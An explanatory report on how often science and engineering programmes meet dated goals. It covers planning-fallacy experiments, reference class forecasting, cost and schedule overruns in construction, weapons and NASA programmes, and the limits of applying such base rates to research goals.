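# Base rates for meeting dated goals in science and engineering programmes

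## Dated goals, base rates and why plans run late

A dated goal is a result that a programme publicly says it will reach by a given date. Governments, companies and research fields often set such goals for hard problems. Canada took one on in 1871, when the colony of British Columbia agreed to join the country on condition that a transcontinental railway reach the west coast by 1881. An economic depression and political changes slowed the work, and the railway was not completed until 1885 (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*). How often do programmes meet goals of this kind?

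An observer in 1871 could have judged the date from the plan itself, by going through the route, the labour and the money and adding up the time. Forecasters call this the inside view. The outside view would have been to forecast from how earlier railways had turned out. Those railways would form the reference class, the past cases that a forecaster chooses as comparable to the new one. A base rate is the share of a reference class in which a given outcome occurred, such as the share of those railways that opened on time. The baseline is the official schedule and budget from which delay and overrun are measured. The railway's baseline schedule was ten years. Its schedule slippage, the gap between the baseline date and the actual date, was four years, or 40% of the planned duration.

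The railway was an engineering problem because its builders knew the governing principles at the start and had to design, build and test. Solving a discovery problem requires finding out something unknown, and nobody can guarantee when that will happen. Some dated goals are hard to classify as either, such as OpenAI's July 2023 goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Alignment means making AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

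### A textbook that took eight years

The terms inside view and outside view come from a failed plan. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education in the 1970s that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. He put together a team to write the curriculum and a textbook. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. The estimates centred on two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

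One member, Seymour Fox, was an expert in curriculum development. Kahneman asked him how other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. Of those that had, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and completed the book eight years later, but the ministry had lost interest by then and nobody ever used it.

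Fox's recollection contains two base rates that are easy to confuse. About 60% of similar teams finished eventually, but none finished within the two and a half years that the most cautious member of the group had allowed. The story is weak evidence because the record was one man's memory, and Kahneman himself calls the close match between seven to ten years and the actual eight a fluke. Fox's own written estimate is more telling. It was among the optimistic ones because he did not use what he knew about similar teams until somebody asked.

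Kahneman's explanation is that the team extrapolated from the chapters they had already written, which were the easier ones, and could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, had earlier explained delays in terms of probability. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs, the weather holds and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen can be large. If a plan has ten independent ways to go wrong, each with a probability of 10%, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. People estimate this chance badly in their heads, and when they allow for delay, their new estimate tends to stay too close to the original. Kahneman and Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to the tendency to expect one's own task to finish sooner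 than similar tasks did, even when one knows how long those took.

### Experiments on the planning fallacy

Buehler and colleagues looked for the same error in people who did not have to persuade a ministry. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, all in the last semester of an honours thesis, and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit. They also asked when the students would submit if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

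| Date the students gave | Mean prediction (days) | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If all went well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Most accurate estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If all went badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students who finished took 55.5 days on average, about 64% longer than their own best estimate. That average excludes four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so it understates the group's delay. Fewer than half finished by the date they had given for the worst case. An optimistic plan can still rank tasks well by duration, even if it underestimates all of them. Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

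A second study, of 104 students, covered ordinary jobs such as essays and bicycle repairs that they meant to finish within a week. They completed 37% of the academic tasks and 43% of the others by the predicted time, although they had felt 74% and 70% certain that they would. Telling some of them beforehand that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which counts against the idea that they were merely trying to look good. Of the 62 students whose academic task had an external deadline, 81% met it, but only 39% met their own earlier prediction. A dated goal can resemble either a deadline or a prediction. Where an outside party will enforce the date and the work is known to be feasible, the low figures for self-made predictions are too pessimistic.

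Buehler and colleagues had 78 students talk aloud while estimating when they would finish a school project. In the 67 usable recordings, 71% of the thoughts concerned plans for the task, 3% things that might go wrong and 7% past experience, nearly all of it past success. When the students later explained why they had once finished late, they gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than those they gave for a friend's lateness. Such explanations make the past seem irrelevant to the next prediction.

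The fourth study tried to correct the error. The researchers gave 123 students a one-hour computer exercise, due in one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, typically about a day before. A third group did this too, then worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story in which they finished on that date. In the first group, 29% finished by their predicted time, compared with 38% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the third group, 60% finished by their predicted time, and their predictions were only slightly optimistic on average.

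Yet the third group's predictions were no more accurate. They missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the first group, because some students had become too pessimistic. Outsiders showed a similar pattern in the fifth study. Given information about students from the first group, they predicted that the work would take 8.5 days on average. The students had predicted 5.5 days, and the work took 6.8. So considering the past can remove a shared bias towards optimism without showing which projects will be late. Removing that bias still helps considerably in estimating the chance that a goal will be met.

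Later researchers have mostly found the bias again, though less consistently than its fame suggests. *Backward planning*, a paper on whether it helps to plan from the end of a task to its start, lists studies that found underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, are more doubtful. They found no general tendency to underestimate time across the studies they reviewed. People often overestimated small tasks, and in software development only projects of at least 100 work hours showed the expected optimism, with a median overrun of about 20%. They add that laboratory tasks are short and offer few surprises, so accurate predictions there are weak evidence about large projects.

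Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. *Self-regulation of time*, a study of how students estimate their work, separates predictions of how long a task takes to perform from predictions of when it will be finished. A person can be right about the hours and wrong about the date, because other things intervene. Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021), in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, found a similar pattern in 759 operations by nine surgeons, who did not underestimate their own operating time but underestimated the total time the room was in use by 17.3%. Dated goals concern completion, so the relevant measure is the less favourable one, which includes the time taken by everything else.

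Psychologists also dispute the cause. The original account is that people know how long similar tasks took but ignore it. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* argues instead that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were and predict accordingly. It cites experiments in which whatever distorted the memory of a duration distorted the prediction in the same way, and notes that correcting the memory is one of the few remedies that has made predictions more accurate as well as less biased. Kevin Thomas, in a thesis on time estimates, likewise concluded that people do take account of tasks they have done before. If memory is at fault, asking an expert to recall similar cases, as Kahneman asked Fox, will not be enough, and a forecaster needs written records.

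### Misrepresentation and selection

Students writing a thesis have little reason to deceive anyone about the date, but the promoter of a public project may have several. Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating time or cost so that a project wins approval. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, treats it as complementary to honest optimism, which explains most where political and organisational pressure is low, while strategic misrepresentation explains most where pressure is high. He rejects bad data and poor models as the main cause because errors would then scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved, and in transport projects they had done neither.

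Direct evidence of lying is scarce. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a survey in which 66% of information technology professionals said they had lied in connection with cost or time predictions. They also quote a transport planner who said that planners often know the real costs and that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. However, the surveys were small, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen do not think anyone has shown that deception is the main cause of overoptimistic time predictions.

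Selecting the most optimistic forecast can make a project late even if forecasters are honest and right on average. Suppose ten teams estimate a job that would take any of them six years, and their estimates range from four to eight years, with an average of six. A funder who wants early results picks the team that estimated four, and the project runs two years late. Economists call this the winner's curse. It gets worse when teams that know less about a job make lower bids. In one study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, 35 software companies estimated the same project. The 17 that had taken part in a preliminary study of it bid as much as 70% more on average than the rest, so a client looking for the lowest price would have passed over the companies that understood the job.

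Some researchers think the role of bias is overstated. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) summarise the critics' argument that large projects are complex and uncertain, that estimators err towards pessimism as well as optimism, and that plain error may account for many overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues regard the matter as unsettled, and some of the critics now accept that bias and error act together.

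A forecaster who uses past outcomes does not have to settle this dispute, because those outcomes already reflect whatever mixture of optimism, deceit, selection and bad luck affected the projects. But this works only if much the same mixture affects the new case. Other things being equal, a record of projects that competed for public funding will give too pessimistic a forecast for a goal that nobody had to promote to win support.

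### Reading a date off past cases

Reference class forecasting is the outside view turned into a procedure. In Flyvbjerg's version it has three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
2. Collect the outcomes of those projects and set out their distribution.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

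A hypothetical programme starts in 2027 and promises a result in four years. Its sponsors find ten completed programmes of the same type, which took 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 15 years. Two of the ten finished within four years, so the base rate for meeting the promised date is 20%. Five finished within six years, so the 50% confidence date is 2033. Eight finished within nine years, so the 80% date is 2036. The 50% and 80% dates use only two facts about the new programme, its start date and its type.

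Including projects that never finish changes the forecast. Suppose the four longest programmes in the list had never delivered anything, like 40% of Fox's curriculum teams. The 50% date would stay at 2033, but there would be no 80% date, because only 60% of such programmes would ever succeed.

Sponsors will object that their programme has advantages the others lacked, and sometimes they will be right. Kahneman and Tversky allowed for this in an earlier, five-step version. After choosing the class and estimating its distribution, the expert makes an estimate from the details of the case, judges how well estimates of that kind have predicted outcomes in the past, and moves the estimate towards the class average accordingly. As a formula:

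corrected estimate = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between such estimates and the results. The ten programmes average 7.4 years. If the expert says four years and r is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 7.4 + 0.5 × (4 − 7.4), or 5.7 years. The corrected estimate equals the average when r is zero and the expert's estimate when r is one. Kahneman and Tversky warned that they had not systematically tested the procedure, and that experts tend to overrate how predictable things are.

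Others have since tested reference class forecasting, mainly on costs. In a review of 61 papers, Cantarelli and colleagues found that its forecasts usually came closer to the final cost than conventional estimates did. In one Turkish study, the method was the most accurate at the early stages of building projects, but statistical models did better once the design was complete. A researcher saw no clear reason to adopt it in Iceland, where estimates for transport works were already fairly good. These comparisons come from construction, where past cases are plentiful and resemble each other, so they only indirectly support using the method on research goals.

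### Which past cases count

Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, which creates the reference class problem. Kahneman and Tversky's example is a publisher forecasting the sales of a new book, who could compare it with other books by the same author, books on the same topic or hardcover novels. The widest class gives the most reliable statistics, but its books are the least comparable to the new one. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book's sales may fall outside their range.

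The ten invented programmes show how much the choice can matter. Suppose four of them used proven methods and took 3, 4, 5 and 6 years, while the other six needed a method that did not yet exist.

| Reference class | Durations (years) | Finished within five years |
|---|---|---|
| All ten programmes | 3 to 15 | 40% |
| Proven methods | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 75% |
| New method needed | 5, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15 | 17% |

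All three percentages are correct. Which one applies depends on whether the new programme needs an unknown method, and its sponsors may disagree about that in good faith. The narrower classes are more relevant but contain only four and six cases, so one different outcome would shift the rate by 25 or 17 percentage points. Someone who knows the outcomes can also pick the class that gives the answer they want. Naming the class before looking at the results gives some protection against this, as does reporting the rates for several plausible classes.

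Changing the unit of measurement sometimes makes different kinds of projects comparable. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that development projects in different technologies may have unrelated absolute costs but comparable percentage overruns, because the percentage reflects how realistic planners are. Delays can likewise be measured as a share of planned duration, so a tunnel and a spacecraft can appear in the same table, provided both projects end.

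Kahneman and Tversky thought some questions might have no usable reference class. One of their examples, in 1977, was the date by which researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia. They wrote that an expert asked for such a date has to rely on the details of the case alone. Flyvbjerg is much more confident in reference class forecasting, but he also concedes that choosing a class becomes harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. He recommends the method above all for projects that are new to the people running them but use well-known techniques. Discovery problems don't fit that description. One can still count how often people who promised a discovery by a certain year delivered it, but that count measures the record of such promises and may be a poor guide to how hard the next problem is.

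### Scoring a goal as met or missed

A base rate is only as reliable as the judgements of whether each goal was met, and programmes have many opportunities to revise what they promised. Whoever compiles a record has to write down the original goal and date, and choose who will judge the outcome, before looking at how each case turned out.

The wording of a dated goal matters because programmes often deliver something smaller than they announced. The planners of the Sydney Opera House expected in 1957 to complete it early in 1963, but Buehler and colleagues note that a scaled-down version opened in 1973. The project was ten years late if that version counts as meeting the goal, and never met it otherwise. The wording should also make clear what kind of claim the date was. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that, among software developers who had just estimated a programming task, 37% said their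 figure assumed no unexpected problems, 27% said it was the most likely outcome and 22% did not know what they had meant by it. Only 9% had given a figure they thought very likely to suffice. A missed date means something different in each case, and aspirations should be recorded separately from forecasts.

Measuring a project against a later baseline hides earlier delay, and the same problem arises with costs. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a report on 31 large Norwegian road projects whose average cost overrun was 0% against the budgets set when work began, but 53% against the estimates parliament had seen when it decided whether to build. A public promise should therefore be scored against the first announced date, with any revised dates recorded beside it.

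Someone outside the programme should judge whether it met its goal, using a test that other outsiders can apply. In the thesis study a course coordinator logged each submission, whereas in the study of weekly tasks the researchers had to rely on the students' own reports of when they had finished. It is easy to verify that a railway has reached the coast, but people can argue much more about whether something has been "solved" or "cured". If the original announcement gave no test, the compiler has to either state one and apply it in the same way to every case or mark the outcome as disputed.

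Base rates here include abandoned and unfinished cases. Of the 37 thesis students, 11 (30%) finished by the date they gave as their best estimate. Excluding the four who had not submitted when the records closed would raise the share to 33%, even though the same number finished on time.

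## Large construction projects

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues at Oxford hold the largest collection of data on how the results of big projects compare with their plans. It grew out of a 2002 study of 258 transport projects. The journalist Dan Gardner, Flyvbjerg's co-author, told the training company Mind Tools (2023) that it covered more than 16,000 projects in about 24 categories, from highways and dams to computer systems and the Olympic Games. PMI (2026), a professional body for project managers, credits Alexander Budzier, another member of the group, with a dataset of more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries.

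*How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) reports that nearly 48% of projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and also delivered the expected benefits. The 8.5% excludes projects that finished on time but over budget, so the share that met their dated goals could be higher.

The 48% figure depends heavily on which projects the researchers managed to collect. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) breaks down the database by project type as it stood in 2023. Of the 11,735 projects listed, 5,403 are in information technology (IT). Weighting each type by its number of projects gives the same 48% on or under budget. Without IT, the share falls to 39%.

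The usual baseline is the budget and schedule at the decision to build, when a parliament, agency or board formally approves the project. In *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) measure time from that decision to the start of commercial operation and exclude inflation from costs.

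### Differences between types of project

In the table below, the cost figures come from *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, and most of the schedule figures come from Flyvbjerg and Budzier. The IT schedule figures come from *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote for the UK Department for Transport. The mean slippage for IT leaves out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end.

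| Project type | Mean cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget | Share finished late | Mean schedule slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 64% | 22% |
| Roads | 16% | 9% | 71% | 20% |
| Rail | 34% | 25% | 80% | 48% |
| Dams | 71% | 35% | 80% | 42% |
| IT | 73% | 18% | about 50% | 28% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 93% | 65% |
| Olympic Games | 159% | 78% | Tokyo 2020 only | 0.3% |

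A forecaster who knew only the type of project would give a solar farm a 78% chance of opening on time and a nuclear plant 7%. The solar figure is based on only 39 projects, but repetition is a plausible explanation. A solar farm consists of thousands of copies of one small unit, so its builders learn quickly and a mistake in one unit costs little. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) analysed 11,011 projects and found that 8.3% of those built from repeated modules went more than 50% over budget, compared with 18.7% of the rest.

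Longer plans do not seem to explain the differences. In the transport data behind the UK report, the expected cost overrun rose from 13% for three-year projects to 30% for ten-year ones, but the trend was no longer statistically significant once the analysts controlled for project type.

The Olympic Games come closest to a goal with an immovable date. Only Tokyo 2020 opened late, because of the Covid-19 pandemic, but every Games in the sample went over budget. The organisers cannot postpone the opening or cut the programme to save money, so when problems arise they spend more. Montreal took 30 years to pay off the debt from the 1976 Games, which went 720% over budget. A fixed date can evidently be very reliable when extra money buys the missing work, such as more builders for a stadium, but this may not hold for programmes that depend on a discovery.

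### Fat tails

The median cost overrun for IT projects is 0% in the UK report, but the mean is 73% in the 2023 breakdown. At least half of the projects cost no more than planned, while a few cost several times as much. Such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than they would under a bell curve.

Dams also go over budget. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) reports that costs more than doubled for two in ten of 245 large dams and more than tripled for one in ten. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's sample of 269 hydroelectric dams, the median overrun was 32% and the mean 96%. The worst, the Višegrad dam of 1980–1995, went 5,142% over budget. Without it the mean would be 77%, while the median would hardly change. Someone building a single dam who wants even odds of staying within budget should therefore add about 32% to the estimate. A government building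 a hundred dams needs to add closer to the mean, because its budget must also cover the extreme overruns.

Sometimes the tail of cost overruns is so fat that the mean has no stable value. Researchers often describe such tails with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a project costs more than x times its estimate is proportional to 1/x^α. If α is 1, doubling x halves the chance, so projects that cost two to four times their estimate contribute as much to the average as those that cost four to eight times, or eight to sixteen times, and the total grows without limit. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* puts α at 0.97 for projects that are not modular, and *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) likewise concludes that IT projects have no calculable average overrun. Real costs are finite, but the average of a sample still depends mostly on whether it includes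 an extreme overrun.

Delays are less extreme than cost overruns. The dams' median schedule slippage was 27%, the mean was 42% and the worst was 402%. A dam scheduled to take four years would take 5.1 years with the median delay and 20 years with the worst.

### Official forecasts in the United Kingdom

Planners normally allow for delay by assessing the risks of the specific project. When Ontario Power Generation approved a tunnel at Niagara in 2004, it allowed an extra 36 weeks on the tunnelling contract, which was meant to give 90% certainty of finishing on time, but the tunnel opened 42 months late.

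In the same year, the UK Department for Transport adopted reference class forecasting as its standard way of correcting cost estimates. Planners increase their base estimate by an "uplift", a percentage taken from the overruns of past projects of the same type. The size of the uplift depends on how much risk the funder will accept. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* enlarged the reference classes, from 46 to 355 projects for rail costs, and added figures for schedules. Of 133 past rail projects, half had slipped by no more than 20%, and 80% had slipped by no more than 61%. A railway with a five-year schedule at final approval therefore has a 50% chance of finishing within six years and an 80% chance of finishing within about eight.

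The update also gives uplifts for earlier stages of planning. For rail costs, the uplift needed for an 80% chance of staying within budget falls from 121% at the first outline to 60% at final approval, but the uplift for a 50% chance stays at 19%. More planning seems to have prevented some of the largest overruns without making the typical estimate more realistic. Oxford Global Projects suggests that planners anchor on their first figure and adjust it too little.

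There is little evidence on whether the uplifts have improved British forecasts. The update relies mainly on small studies of the method elsewhere. In one study of 56 construction projects, the method predicted both cost and duration better than two standard techniques, and it did best when the reference class came from the same company. In another, on infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, a statistical model based on the causes of past overruns did better than the method. The update also includes data on 202 British roads, about nine in ten of which exceeded their base estimates. Those estimates exclude any allowance for risk, so the data do not show whether projects stayed within budgets that included an uplift. A proper test would take many projects with uplifts meant to give an 80% chance of staying within budget, and check whether about a fifth exceeded their budgets. Oxford Global Projects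 also has an interest in the answer, since it holds the database from which it calculates the uplifts.

The Edinburgh tram, an early project to use the method, exceeded its forecast, and critics cite it as a failure. Flyvbjerg's side replies that projects should exceed an 80% forecast one time in five, and that the tram's planners later went back to conventional estimates. This defence is fair, but it also means that one successful project would be no evidence for the method.

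### The dispute over the data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, the critics who cited the tram, called several of Flyvbjerg's findings myths in 2018 and likened them to fake news. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied just as sharply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). Much of the quarrel is about tone, but three of the disagreements affect how reliable the percentages are.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the original 258 transport projects, 86% of which went over budget, were not a representative sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree, and say they pointed this out in 2002. They had included every project with reliable data, and they argue that this makes the record look too good, because well-run projects keep better accounts and managers with bad results have reason to hide them. They also answer that the sample was large enough to give statistically significant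 results, but significance only addresses chance, and a large sample can still be biased.

Later data cast some doubt on the claim that the sample makes projects look better than they are. In 2019 the group had data on 963 roads, of which 72% had gone over budget, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 24%. By 2023 it had data on 2,250 roads, of which 58% had gone over budget, and the average overrun was 16%. The added roads may have been smaller or simpler, but the share over budget fell by 14 percentage points as the sample grew, so it is not yet a settled base rate.

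The second disagreement is about the baseline. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would measure from the budget when contracts are signed, which comes later and usually gives smaller overruns. They cite the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that only 34% of 542 projects went over budget. The reply points out that the institute measured mainly from contract award, assumed no early overrun where early figures were missing, and removed 56 extreme cases. Of 51 projects whose data the institute collected itself, 65% went over budget. An earlier study by Love himself found overruns in 95% of 58 Australian projects, measured from the contract.

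Both baselines are legitimate, the contract baseline for assessing the builder and the decision baseline for assessing what politicians knew when they approved the project. For a dated goal, even the decision baseline may be too late. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that governments often commit to a project well before they formally approve it, and that overruns measured from the earlier commitment are typically larger.

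Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also attribute overruns to complexity and changes of scope, such as a decision to add stations to a railway after approval. Flyvbjerg's side regards these as intermediate causes, arguing that planners know scope tends to grow and repeating his point that honest errors would scatter around zero. But they need not, because when costs can rise much further than they can fall, an honest planner who gives the single most likely figure will be too low more often than not. And even if planners are biased, when a city asks for a longer railway and gets it late, the delay does not show that the original line would have been late. The database therefore probably overstates how often builders would have missed the goal as first announced, though nobody in this exchange measures by how much.

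### Uniqueness bias

Sponsors can reject any base rate by saying that their project has no comparable predecessors. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the leaders of 219 completed IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. In the fitted model, the risk of an overrun of at least 76% rose from 1% for projects rated one to 37% for those rated ten.

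The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated seven or more, and for every one they found an earlier or simultaneous project in the same organisation or industry. *The Uniqueness Trap*, a version for managers by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, describes a Czech warehouse system whose manager had rated it ten. His company was already running the same software at nearly 1,000 other sites, but nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before.

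The managers rated their projects after they had ended, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think it more likely that the belief in uniqueness caused the overruns, but they acknowledge their data cannot rule out the reverse. The study also found no link between perceived uniqueness and delay, although it had schedule data for only 108 projects. Its results are therefore a good reason to look harder for comparable cases, but they do not show that programmes which think themselves unique finish later.

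### Applying the record to research

Flyvbjerg and colleagues doubt that any project is truly unique. They do not count even the Moon landing as unique, because NASA's leaders held that the basic knowledge and technology for it already existed. That reasoning suits engineering problems, but when a project depends on knowledge that has yet to be discovered, an earlier project with a similar description may be a poor guide to how long the discovery will take.

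Almost every project in the database relied on known principles. Engineers knew how to build a dam before work began at Višegrad, and utilities had run nuclear plants for decades before many of the delayed ones opened. The delays show how poorly people plan, fund and coordinate work that they know can be done. Research programmes also do such work when they hire staff or build equipment, and comparing them with construction projects is reasonable for those tasks.

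The database also cannot show how often projects fail altogether, because the researchers measure overrun when a project opens, which excludes abandoned projects. This probably matters little for roads and dams, nearly all of which open eventually once construction is under way. In research, the same method could exclude most goals. If a field announced ten goals, reached two of them 30% late and never reached the other eight, its average slippage would be recorded as 30%.

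Construction data can still provide a minimum estimate for less familiar work. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear reactors, which no country had yet done as a planned programme. He used the cost risk of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, reasoning that an unfamiliar job lasting decades could hardly be less risky, and Sweden adopted the approach. By the same reasoning, a research programme planned for four years would take 4.8 years at the median and 6.4 years at the 80% level if it slipped only as much as past rail projects. This assumes that the research is at least as hard to schedule as a railway, and it sets no upper limit.

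## Weapons and spacecraft built on unproven technology

Missiles and space telescopes are engineering projects, like dams, but their designs often depend on parts that nobody has yet built or tested. Researchers have compared planned and actual dates for such programmes since the 1950s, and their data give some idea of how much delay unproven technology adds.

### RAND's study of aircraft and missiles

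RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, needed to know how far it could trust contractors' predictions. Marshall and Meckling's *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962), written in 1959, compared early estimates with later results. It covered only the stage at which engineers turn tested ideas into usable equipment, not basic research. That stage includes developing a new jet aircraft, for example, but not the first jet engine.

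Marshall and Meckling had dates for ten weapon systems, all of which entered service late. The systems took 1.1 to 2.5 times as long as planned, with an average of 1.5, and the average delay was two years. The worst was five years late on a plan of about 3.3 years. These figures probably understate the problem, because where several early estimates existed, Marshall and Meckling used dates that kept the error small. Budget cuts can't explain the delays, since none of the ten programmes had received less money than planned.

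The cost data covered 22 systems. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for inflation and for changes in the number of units ordered, and technical experts rated how large an advance each system was meant to be.

| Technical advance | Systems | Mean ratio of latest to earliest cost estimate (first analyst) | Same ratio (second analyst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
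| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Cargo aircraft mostly used engines that were already flying, whereas missiles needed new guidance and propulsion. Ambitious systems were also harder to predict individually. In the first analyst's figures, the ratios for large advances ranged from 1.0 to 14.7. Three systems with ratios near the bottom had no surviving estimate from early in the programme, so their "earliest" figures already reflected much of what the engineers had learned.

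The experts may have known which programmes had gone badly when they rated them, and this would exaggerate the pattern. The table also covers only costs. Marshall and Meckling write that dates, too, were more accurate for less ambitious projects, but they do not break down the ten delays by ambition.

Systems came much closer to their performance goals than to their cost or schedule goals. Most fell short of their specifications in some respect, but usually only slightly, because the military penalised contractors more for poor performance than for lateness. Marshall and Meckling also complained about promises that something was "technically feasible". Almost anything is feasible given enough time and money, so nobody can check such a promise unless it includes a cost and a date.

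Peck and Scherer (1962), in *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, studied 12 weapon programmes and seven commercial products in detail at Harvard Business School. Williamson quotes their finding that cost overruns tended to be larger in programmes with longer delays, the opposite of what one might expect if managers spent extra money to avoid delay. He also cites an estimate of 0.57 for the correlation between the two in weapons programmes. Technical trouble probably causes both, and a late programme must also keep paying its staff.

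### Technology readiness levels

RAND's experts had only three categories of technical advance. In the 1980s NASA introduced a finer scale, the technology readiness level, which the US Department of Defense later adopted.

| Level | What engineers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works |
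| 4 | Tested a component in the laboratory |
| 5 | Tested a component in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, on the ground or in space |
| 7 | Demonstrated a system prototype in space |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it for flight |
| 9 | Used the system successfully on a mission |

In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) used the scale to analyse 28 NASA programmes. Because a spacecraft contains many technologies at different levels, they averaged the levels of its components, giving more weight to the expensive ones, and rounded down. They then compared this starting level with schedule slippage as a percentage of the first estimate.

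| Level at the start | Mean slippage observed | Mean slippage from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

The fitted curve is:

mean slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

Each additional level reduces the expected slippage by about 43%. A programme that starts at level 6 with a five-year schedule should, on average, take 29% longer than planned, or 6.4 years. For an 80% chance of finishing on time, it should allow a margin of about 43%, or just over seven years in total. To calculate this margin, Dubos and colleagues assumed that slippage follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is a quarter of the range between the smallest and largest slippage. At level 6 the fitted range runs from zero to about 67%, so the standard deviation is about 17 percentage points. The 80% point of a bell curve lies 0.84 standard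 deviations above the mean, which gives a margin of 29 + 0.84 × 17, or about 43%. By the same calculation, a five-year programme that starts at level 4 should take 9.4 years on average and needs 11.6 years for an 80% chance of finishing on time.

The curve is less precise than it looks, because the 94% of variation it accounts for is among only five averages, each based on about six programmes. At level 6 it gives 29%, but the real average was 20%, and using that average would reduce the margin from 43% to 34%. Individual programmes varied widely, and at every level at least one finished almost exactly on schedule. The data were too sparse to test the bell-curve assumption. *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011), a published comment, later examined this and other assumptions. The general pattern is more credible than the formula because it agrees with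 RAND's results from a different period and type of programme.

None of the 28 programmes started below level 4, so the curve provides no evidence about earlier stages. Even level 1 requires that somebody has already observed the basic principles. A discovery problem therefore starts below level 1, and extending the curve to cover it would be a guess.

### Missions with a fixed launch window

Some programmes avoid delay because they cannot easily move the date. Bitten (2008), in *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends*, reports that 40 robotic NASA missions overran their schedules by 22% on average. In another sample, 56 missions to Earth orbit slipped by 38.3%, but ten planetary missions slipped by 3.9%. A spacecraft bound for another planet has to leave when Earth and that planet are suitably placed, and a team that misses a Mars launch window must wait about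 two years for the next.

The planetary missions were on time, but only 30% of them fully succeeded and another 30% failed completely. Of the missions in Earth orbit, 84% fully succeeded. The planetary missions were also more complex on average, and ten missions are too few to separate the effect of the deadline from the difficulty of the journey.

Extra spending can sometimes make up for a short schedule, as it does for the Olympic Games. The Mars Exploration Rover team had 33 months, which reviewers thought was too short. Its managers added double and triple shifts and built extra test equipment, and the cost rose from $299 million to $420 million.

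### NASA's record in 2026

NASA's latest figures look much better than these older ones. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews all NASA projects expected to cost more than $250 million. GAO's *NASA* (2026), published in July, covers 36 projects, 18 of them in development, the phase in which NASA builds and tests hardware. Only two of the 18 slipped in the previous year, by one month each. But the cumulative delay of the projects in development rose to 14 years, from 13.1 the year before.

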